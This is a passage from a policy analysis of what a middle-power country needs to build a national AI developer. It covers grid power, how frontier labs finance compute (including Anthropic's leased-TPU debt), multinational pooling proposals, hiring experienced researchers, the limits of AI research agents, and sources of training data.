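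Suppose a minister announces a 500 MW AI campus. The grid operator has agreed to supply 100 MW in 2029 and is still studying the rest. If the 100 MW also has to cover cooling, about 70 to 80 MW is left for computing equipment, enough for roughly 55,000 to 64,000 H100s. The country could do the 78-day run with that, but estimates of what it can train should exclude the other 400 MW until the operator finishes its study.

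## Check who would pay, and for how long

Even with a licence and a grid connection, a project needs someone to pay for it every year. A follower that spends $200 million a year on research compute spends $800 million over four years. If it has to triple its budget every year to keep up, the total is $8 billion, with two-thirds of that in the last year. A parliament can easily approve the first year without asking who will pay for the fourth. American companies keep raising their spending because they expect customers to repay it. A government therefore needs to know where its developer's revenue would come from, as well as how much money it can raise.

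### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares their latest forecasts with those from the start of the year:

| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
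| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

At this rate, the four companies spend the price of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, $38 billion, every 19 days. They have indicated they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion.

A rival developer would need to spend less than these figures suggest. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment went to businesses other than its cloud division, and much of the new computing capacity will serve customers. But the figures show how much companies will spend when they expect revenue in return. Amazon's chief executive believes its cloud revenue can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

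Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies with negative free cash flow have to draw on savings or borrow, and lenders want to know who will repay them.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

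Anthropic is a more useful comparison for a national developer, because it needed far more money than it earned. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of loans behind the plan, of which $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs.

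The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, rather than Anthropic itself. The lenders are investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. AI XPV Platform uses that money to buy the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

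If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs. It must then cover the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom takes this risk because it makes money when customers install more TPUs.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
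| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the A2 lenders had charged the same interest rate as the B lenders, the loan would have cost up to $660 million more a year. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the B lenders are also repaid last.

Repaying all $34.5 billion over five years at about 6 percent interest would take roughly $8.2 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire yearly revenue when it announced the plan. The lenders were betting that revenue would grow. By May 2026 it was running at more than $47 billion a year, so the same payments would have taken about a sixth of it.

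Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. At each site, a project company borrows the construction money and leases the finished building to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, the first lease lasts ten years and the debt carries 7.75 percent interest. The developer, TeraWulf, has promised to finish the buildings, and it gave Google rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for Google's support.

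In both deals, the lenders provide cash now because Anthropic has promised to pay later and a richer company will cover much of the loss if the payments stop. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the frontier. That seems right for Anthropic, but few companies have ever grown so fast, so its case is weak evidence of what lenders would do for a slower-growing one.

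The arrangement could also go wrong for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the company's stock-market prospectus and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. Its customers, though, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic still has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments to fall back on, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion and had computing costs of $5.6 billion.

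### What a state-backed developer can offer lenders

A state-backed developer could copy much of this arrangement. Its government can provide land and a grid connection, and a treasury with good credit can replace Broadcom as guarantor. The loan might even be cheaper than Anthropic's, and cheap borrowing can save almost as much as half-price chips. But Broadcom gets TPU sales in return for its risk, while a treasury gets nothing in return unless it also takes shares in the developer.

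A chip supplier could guarantee the loan instead. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing capacity by 2028, but that capacity is for frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. As long as Broadcom can sell everything it makes to customers of that size, it has little reason to guarantee a weaker customer's debts.

The chips are worth less as loan collateral in countries that need American export licences, because a lender that seized them might need the US government's permission to sell them to another local owner.

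The biggest gap is revenue. Anthropic's loans came to about 5.5 times its yearly revenue at the time of the announcement. At the same ratio, a national developer with $200 million in yearly revenue could borrow about $1.1 billion, enough to build and equip 29 MW at Epoch AI's prices. Lenders would probably offer less to a company growing more slowly than Anthropic.

A state guarantee can get round this, since lenders care less about a developer's customers if the treasury will repay the loan when the developer can't. But if the developer never finds customers, taxpayers repay the whole loan. A finance ministry should treat a guarantee for a developer with little revenue as likely public spending, even if it doesn't appear in this year's budget.

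### Where the money could come from

A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings, is probably the most convenient source of money because it can commit billions for a decade without a yearly vote in parliament. But few countries outside the Gulf have a large enough fund, and one that has to earn a return may prefer shares in a leading American lab to shares in a domestic lab that is behind.

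Most governments would have to use their budgets. Canada plans to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The government is buying shares, so Cohere doesn't have to repay the money on a fixed schedule. The investment would cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It could still pay for several years of following at the 2025 price, but if the cost started at $200 million and tripled every year, the money would run out early in the third year.

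Foreign investors can also contribute money, and some bring useful business relationships. Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz are investing in Cohere alongside the Canadian government. But private investors can decline to pay the next, larger bill. They may also want a say in the company, which makes the project less sovereign.

Governments could also promise to be customers. Brookings points out that public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction work a year. Committing 0.1 percent of that to a European developer would give it €2 billion in yearly revenue, enough to pay for about 270 MW of computing capacity. Lenders could also lend against a binding contract for several years, much as they can against Anthropic's lease.

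Government procurement is the most promising source of funding for a country without a wealth fund, because the money is already in ministries' budgets. But a ministry that has to buy the national model may get a worse one than it could have downloaded for free, and the developer has less reason to improve if its sales are guaranteed. International procurement rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings suggests using the national security exceptions, which would fit a defence ministry better than a tax office.

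### Does money bind hardest?

Money is most plausibly the binding constraint when a country wants to keep pace with the leaders. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that no middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

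They warn that these figures are unreliable, and the estimate for training runs may be too high for an efficient developer. They project $1.1 billion for 2026, while the 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier would cost about $190 million. The conclusion holds at either price, because OpenAI's research compute alone costs roughly $25 billion in 2026, and few governments could pay that every year for a company with hardly any customers.

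Many governments could afford a less ambitious aim, such as one large training run, or a year of following the frontier at what MiniMax and Z.ai spent in 2025. But if the cost triples every year, money becomes the main constraint in the third or fourth year, unless the developer has found customers by then.

The richest buyers can run short of other things before they run out of money. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A state with a large wealth fund could likewise have enough money but too few chips or licences, or too little electricity.

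Cheaper chips are therefore most useful to a follower with a fixed budget and no wealth fund, but they don't help for long. Half-price chips would save such a developer about an eighth of its spending. If its costs triple every year, cost growth would cancel that saving in about six weeks.

### Sharing the bill

Countries that can't afford a programme alone could share one. Abecassis and colleagues explain that this suits AI because the cost of developing a model, unlike the cost of running it, doesn't rise with the number of users. A second country can therefore join a training programme without making the training more expensive.

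Suppose five countries can each spend $400 million a year on research compute. A programme built around a single run of 10^26 FLOP needs between $830 million and $1.95 billion, so none of them could fund it alone, but together they could cover even the high estimate. If the cost of a frontier programme triples every year, though, it grows fivefold in less than 18 months. Their combined budget would then cover only as much of the cost as one country's budget does now.

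Pooling the chips that countries already have would not be enough for long either. Abecassis and colleagues cite a count of AI clusters in October 2025, which put the total for the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents. That count is clearly too low, since its total for the whole United States was smaller than Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI alone. Taken at face value, 79,000 is about the middle of the range for the programme above, but using them all would require every owner to give up all its chips for a year.

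The proposals for sharing differ in what they would build:

- Brookings would have Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate their shared training runs and computing on AI for factories, robots and critical infrastructure, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.
- Abecassis and colleagues want a frontier developer with a few central sites. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff and receive access in proportion.
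- The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends a jointly governed "CERN for AI" with frontier-scale computing, after the European particle physics laboratory.
- Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes a publicly owned frontier lab for the EU, Canada and Australia, which other allies could join later.

Brookings' plan has the most detailed rules for keeping members in. Countries and companies that contribute money, technology, energy, data or orders would get matching rights to the shared computing and inventions. Members would also commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. A supermajority would approve major spending, so no single country could block it. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but couldn't divert shared equipment to them.

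Brookings estimates that all this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It suggests a common European bond to fill part of the gap. But the EU's members must agree unanimously on its long-term budget, and opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court.

Leicht gives a price for reaching the frontier itself, about $500 billion over four years:

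| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres (about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, 5–6 GW) | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

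These figures are Leicht's rough guesses. The data centre estimate is roughly a third to a half higher than Epoch AI's price for the same number of gigawatts, partly because the lab would have to pay extra for construction expertise and for chips in a crowded market. If chips make up 39 percent of the data centre cost, half-price chips would save about $55 billion, or 11 percent of the whole project, which is less than the payments for political support.

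Spread over four years, the project costs $125 billion a year. Without any contribution from Canada or Australia, that is about 0.7 percent of the EU's GDP, calculated from Brookings' purchasing figure, which it puts at 13.6 percent of GDP. A bloc of that size could find the money if its governments wanted the project enough, but Leicht doubts that they will.

The EU already offers a small shared training run. EuroHPC JU (2026), which manages the EU's jointly funded supercomputers, held a competition to train one frontier model with up to 2.5 percent of its computing capacity for a year. The 10^26 FLOP run would need about 10,700 H100s for a year. EuroHPC would need the equivalent of about 430,000 H100s for that to be 2.5 percent of its capacity. Jupiter, a large public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 chips.

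### Airbus and Gaia-X

Many supporters of pooling hope to repeat the success of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and Public AI's *Airbus for AI* is named after it. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to link data and cloud services across many providers.

Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet. It was responsible for delivering aircraft, and its first customers placed binding orders. Gaia-X was an association that wrote standards and had little capital. No single organisation was responsible for a finished product, and after years of meetings and pilot projects, Gaia-X had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

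Governments can use the comparison to judge a joint AI project by asking who will deliver the model, who has already paid, and who has promised to buy it. A declaration signed by twenty ministers could lack all three. The planned merger of Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha does better because it would create one company responsible for the product, with Canadian public money behind it. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that regulators still have to approve the merger.

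But this approach is harder to apply to AI models than to aircraft. An airline can fly the same plane for decades, while a model may fall behind free alternatives within months. A government that placed a five-year order would have to insist on regular new versions and the right to cancel if they were worse than the best open-weight model. Lenders would then see the order as less certain revenue, so it would be hard to write a contract that protects both them and the government.

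Public ownership could make member countries more patient. In Leicht's plan, governments would own the lab and could sell shares later if it succeeded, but a country that left early would lose its investment. The risk of that loss might hold a coalition together through a change of government, but it would also make ministers more reluctant to join.

### Constraints that pooling leaves in place

Pooling mainly helps with money. It can also help with electricity, since partners can build wherever a grid connection is available soonest, and it gives a project more researchers to choose from. Chatham House expects pooling to give the EU more bargaining power and some autonomy, but not to make it a frontier leader.

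Pooling resources does little to secure a supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their partnership would depend on American GPUs. Leicht shares Brookings' worry that Washington would use export licences to hinder a joint project, since a government willing to restrict frontier models is unlikely to allow unlimited chip sales to a project designed to match them.

In response, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory that American companies need. Carrying out the threat would be dangerous, because the coalition needs the same supply chain to make its own chips. It would also use up leverage that Winter-Levy and co-authors consider valuable in almost every future they examine, including futures where a country only wants access to American models.

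The United States could also try to split the coalition, for example by offering one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money and equipment in advance, with no way to take it back.

Such terms take time to negotiate, and delay is expensive when costs triple every year. The EU took nearly 18 months to go from announcing its AI gigafactories, which are large shared data centres, to inviting bids for them. In that time, the cost of following the frontier would have grown about fivefold, enough to cancel the advantage of combining five equal budgets.

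## Check researchers and know-how

Pooling gives a project more researchers to choose from, but the team still needs someone who has trained a large model before. Few people have, and most of them work for companies that pay more than any government does.

### The people a frontier model takes

The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are still one of the clearest public lists of the jobs involved. They list about 280 people, in teams for pre-training, long documents, images, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Within pre-training, separate groups prepared the data, scaled up the cluster and checked that the hardware was computing correctly. Another group, titled "training run babysitting", watched the run and dealt with whatever went wrong.

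A laboratory needs all of these teams from the start. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that someone has to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and merge what works into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so staffing is a binding constraint for a laboratory with fifty good theorists and no cluster engineers.

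Author lists and company filings give a rough idea of the numbers:

| Developer or model | People | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 280 | Credited contributors |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | more than 500 | Credited contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 200 | Credited contributors, including data annotators and business staff |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 (2025) | more than 3,000 | Credited contributors to a family of models |
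| MiniMax (September 2025) | 385 | All employees |
| Z.ai (June 2025) | 883 | All employees |

Author lists are a poor measure of staff size, because some contributors helped for only a week, and Google's list is long partly because so many of its teams work on its models. The Chinese figures are more useful to a middle power, and they suggest that a fast follower needs between 200 and 900 people. Keeping pace with the leading labs takes more people. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, although many of them sold or supported products.

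### Why graduates are not enough

A country with thousands of AI graduates a year may still struggle to find the few hundred people it needs. Most graduates have trained only small models, on a handful of chips, and large runs fail in ways that small ones don't.

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 50,000-chip cluster would have about one an hour. A team that needs half an hour to find the fault and restart would lose a third of its time, so the 78-day run priced earlier would take 117 days. A team whose automatic recovery restarts training in three minutes would lose about 5 percent. Meta, whose engineers had done this before, kept its losses below 10 percent.

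Hardware faults are easy to notice, but a model can also stop learning properly while every chip works. Somebody then has to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier saved copy. Waiting too long or going back too readily wastes days of computing. Experience probably matters most in these decisions, and a researcher can't get it without access to a large cluster.

Nobody publishes a count of people who have worked on very large training jobs. If twenty developers have run such jobs with a few hundred people each, the worldwide total is several thousand, and far fewer have been in charge. A ministry assessing a national project should therefore ask who will lead pre-training, reinforcement learning and the cluster, and what the largest job each person has run is. This information is much more useful than the number of people in the country with doctorates.

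### Where leading researchers work

The best-known data on researcher migration come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) by MacroPolo, a former Chicago think tank. It counts researchers as leading if they had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a selective machine learning conference, and treats the country where they took their first degree as their country of origin. In its 2022 sample, which MacroPolo considers roughly the top 20 percent of the field, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China.

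The American lead was larger among the top 2 percent of researchers, whom MacroPolo identified using a much more selective category of paper. Of these, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China, leaving nearly a third in all other countries combined. Those countries have a much smaller share of the world's AI computing. Research talent in this sense is not the main constraint on the larger middle powers, although many of the best graduates leave some of them, including India.

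Conference papers don't directly measure the ability to train a frontier model, though. The leading labs now publish little of their most valuable work, so someone who has spent three years on Claude's pre-training may have no recent papers, while a mathematician who has never used more than eight chips may have several. MacroPolo's figures are also four years old.

Researchers who reach the United States tend to stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers (again, those with a NeurIPS paper) who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. People often move between employers, though. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic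 were to leave for OpenAI. These moves spread know-how quickly among American labs, but a government elsewhere benefits only if it can persuade some of these people to come home.

### What it costs to hire them

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, including those who do no research. Sought-after individuals can get far more. Bloomberg reported that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, a package worth more than $200 million over several years.

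Governments pay far less than this. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has hired from frontier labs, advertised packages of £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025. The top of that range is about $190,000, or an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award, which comes on top of salary.

A national laboratory doesn't have to pay every employee what OpenAI pays. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent on staff at a rate of $144 million a year, or roughly $160,000 per employee, so a country that recruits well from its own universities could fill most posts at something like public-sector pay. Only the few posts that need experience are expensive. Twelve people at $5 million a year would cost $60 million, and another 200 at Z.ai's average would cost $33 million, for a total of $93 million a year, which is well within a follower's budget.

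The difficulty is often political. A minister who pays an engineer thirty times the head of government's salary will have to explain it in parliament. A separate company can pay such salaries more easily than a ministry and can also offer shares. The Emirates, whose state research institutes recruit abroad, have fewer political obstacles.

Researchers also want computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than 200 H100-equivalents of research computing per employee. A follower with 10,000 H100s and 200 researchers would have 50 per researcher. Half-price chips would raise this to about 63, so a lab trying to hire an experienced researcher from OpenAI would still be offering much less computing power. It could offer other things, such as the freedom to publish or a senior role that would take years to reach in California.

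### What the papers leave out

Developers used to publish how they trained their models. OpenAI largely stopped with GPT-4, whose report withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Kaplan likewise disclosed how few FLOP most Claude models used, but not the methods that made it possible to use so few.

Some developers still publish a lot but leave out important details. Meta's Llama 3 paper gives the approximate mixture of its pre-training data: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent other languages. It doesn't identify most of the sources or provide the filters used to remove low-quality pages. A laboratory that copied the percentages with worse pages would get a worse model and might not know why.

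Records of failure are even rarer. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, an early large language model, along with the model. Meta's engineers trained it on 992 chips and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. They often got past an instability by returning to an earlier saved copy and making the model learn more slowly. A newcomer can learn from a recipe which settings worked in the end, but not which others the original team tried first or how much computing those attempts used.

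The best evidence that current secrets are valuable is Anthropic's effort to keep them. In late 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data on how the company does research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. That explanation fits the rest of the evidence, though a company might say the same about material that is merely embarrassing.

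We can estimate what such secrets are worth in chips. Ho and colleagues found that each year developers need about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same quality. The earlier comparison of a follower and a leader assumed that the follower learned every improvement immediately. If it learns them six months late instead, it needs about 2.4 times (√6) as much computing as the leader for the same result, so its 50,000 chips are worth about 20,000 of the leader's.

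Learning the leaders' methods seven weeks late would more than cancel the 26 percent of extra computing that half-price chips buy. This estimate is crude, because the sixfold figure comes from released models and reflects methods that were already partly public. Even so, a government that could have only one should probably choose a few engineers who know what the leading labs did last quarter over half-price chips.

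### How know-how leaks

Secrets in AI don't last long, as the four-month lag of open-weight models shows. Many spread through papers. For example, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025 with a new method for preventing sudden instability, and published the method. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see its design, but not its training data or the experiments that led to the design.

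Reproducing published work is also getting easier. CORE-Bench is a test in which an AI model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. A small laboratory can therefore have AI agents check dozens of published ideas, work that would once have occupied much of its staff. This works best when the original researchers published their code, which leading labs rarely do for their best methods.

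Researchers who leave a lab take with them knowledge that its papers omit. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move to a rival immediately, though taking confidential documents is still illegal. Middle powers have also benefited from researchers changing jobs. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded France's Mistral in 2023 and released a good small model within months. But their knowledge goes out of date, and at the present pace a recruit who left a leading lab a year ago may have missed most of what matters now.

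### How DeepSeek caught up

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most encouraging example for a newcomer. It started in July 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier.

DeepSeek has followed the frontier closely, mostly with people trained in China. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, many of them for only a year. So a country doesn't need a large group of returnees from OpenAI to follow the frontier closely.

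But DeepSeek had advantages that a new national laboratory would lack. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s by 2021, so its engineers had run large numbers of chips for years before the company existed. High-Flyer's profits paid for the work, and DeepSeek could recruit from a very large pool of strong graduates. DeepSeek released R1 more than three years after High-Flyer built the cluster.

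DeepSeek then made it easier for others to follow. The R1 paper describes the reinforcement learning method and includes a section on approaches that failed, which companies rarely publish. A lab starting today can build on this work, but it also faces leading labs that have far more computing power than they had in 2025 and use AI to do much of their research.

### Can AI agents replace the missing staff?

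If AI can do a researcher's work, a country might be able to buy the staff it can't hire. The best figures come from OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for agents working without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
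| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. Their success at monitoring helps a new laboratory, because people experienced in that job are among the hardest to find. According to OpenAI's September report, agents are also good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

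However, these agents work in an organisation that already knows how to train frontier models. OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks, and the agents use code that experts have spent years improving. According to the September report, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. A laboratory without experienced people is short of the judgement that the agents still depend on.

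Agents are also expensive. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. This matches Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, almost four times what Z.ai spent per employee. A laboratory that gave 200 researchers the same help would pay $120 million a year, nearly as much as MiniMax spent on all its research compute in 2025. OpenAI itself pays less than customer prices because it runs the agents on its own capacity, without a profit margin.

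### Does the help narrow the gap?

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up a leading lab. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

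The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models. Other signs of acceleration are harder to interpret. In July, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic and found it consistent with researchers working a little over twice as fast, unless the extra code was just longer or barely useful. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of its own employees was too small and too coarse to show much.

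Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

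Labour here includes work by AI agents. Once the extra research compute is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

By the same formula, if agents double everyone's effective labour, a leader that also doubles its research compute makes progress twice as fast. A follower with a fixed number of chips speeds up by only 46 percent because its experiments have to wait for computing time, so the gap between them widens. The extra computing from half-price chips would speed up the follower's research by only 11 percent, which it could also get from about a fifth more research labour.

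For a country starting from almost nothing, the absolute gain from agents may matter more than the comparison with the leader. A team of 100 with good agents might now do what took 300 people in 2024. Agents could therefore let countries that lack the staff today build a useful national model, or even complete a single strong training run, although they make it harder to keep pace with the leader.

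The leaders also have better agents than they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results of public models alone are compatible with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in METR's own tests that public models are improving quickly too, so a follower can buy increasingly capable models. But the follower gets each model after the lab that made it has used it for research.

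A laboratory that relies on hosted agents could also lose access to them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, and in June 2026 Washington's order cut off foreign users within a day. A laboratory that had replaced half its engineers with hosted agents would have lost half its workforce. It would be safer to run an open-weight model on its own chips as a backup, though that would leave fewer chips for research. The laboratory would also need to keep enough experienced people to finish a training run without agents.

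## Check training data

A laboratory with chips and experienced staff still needs training data: text from the public web, text in the national language, tasks for reinforcement learning, and records of how people use the finished product. These differ so much in price and ownership that a laboratory that says it lacks data may have a problem that a small grant would fix or one that no budget could.

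### Text from the public web

Public web text is available for free from the nonprofit Common Crawl, which copied 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts in February 2026 (Common Crawl, 2026). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of useful public text. Switzerland's Apertus model used 15 trillion, so the leading developers will probably run short of web text before a middle power does.

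Most web pages are poor training material, so the main work is sorting them. The Apertus team used software to score pages for quality (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). For much of its text, the team trained on the best third of pages at first and only the best tenth towards the end, when it also added more mathematics and code. The choice between good public collections made little difference. Replacing 30 percent of the mixture with the best collection raised a small test model's average score from 44.7 to 45.4.

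Developers can also pay to license text. A fast follower could afford one deal as large as Google's or OpenAI's, but not a dozen. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years.

### Text in national languages

English accounts for 49.5 percent of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Slovak, with about five million native speakers, has a larger share than Hindi, with roughly 600 million. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, gets very different results by estimating each language's share of all web content, partly from figures on speakers and internet access:

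| Language | Share of websites (W3Techs) | Share of web content (OBDILCI, ±20%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | below 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Slovak | 0.4% | – |

The Hindi figure from W3Techs dates from August 2025, and Hindi is still missing from the 2026 list, which only goes down to 0.1 percent. The two estimates for Hindi differ more than thirtyfold, so neither is reliable enough for planning a budget. But by a common rule of thumb, both imply too little text to train a large model on Hindi alone. The rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, is at least 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. A 15-trillion-token collection with the same mix of languages as W3Techs' websites would hold about 90 billion tokens of Arabic and fewer than 15 billion of Hindi. At OBDILCI's higher share, it would still hold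 only 570 billion tokens of Hindi.

A developer aiming at the frontier trains mostly on English and code, whatever language its users speak. English has the most text, including most of the scientific literature. Code is also plentiful, and a computer can check whether a program works, which makes code well suited to reinforcement learning. Much of what a model learns this way carries over to other languages. For example, a model that has learned to solve equations from English textbooks can usually solve them in Arabic.

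Local knowledge carries over between languages less well than general ability does. A model can't learn Slovak court procedure or Hindi slang from English pages, and it may write a rare language badly even if it reasons well. A shortage of local text therefore limits how well a model handles local topics and languages much more than it limits general ability.

Governments are in a good position to fix this shortage because national libraries, broadcasters, courts and parliaments hold text that web crawlers can't reach. In 2024, researchers in Norway's Mímir project tested the value of such archives by training models with and without copyrighted material. Newspapers and non-fiction books improved the models' results in Norwegian, but fiction may have made them worse.

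Training a model for a particular language can cost little. The Hong Kong company Votee says it trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000, according to *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026). For Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, the Apertus team compiled 46,923 training examples, including dictionary entries and translated sentences.

### Copyright and opt-outs

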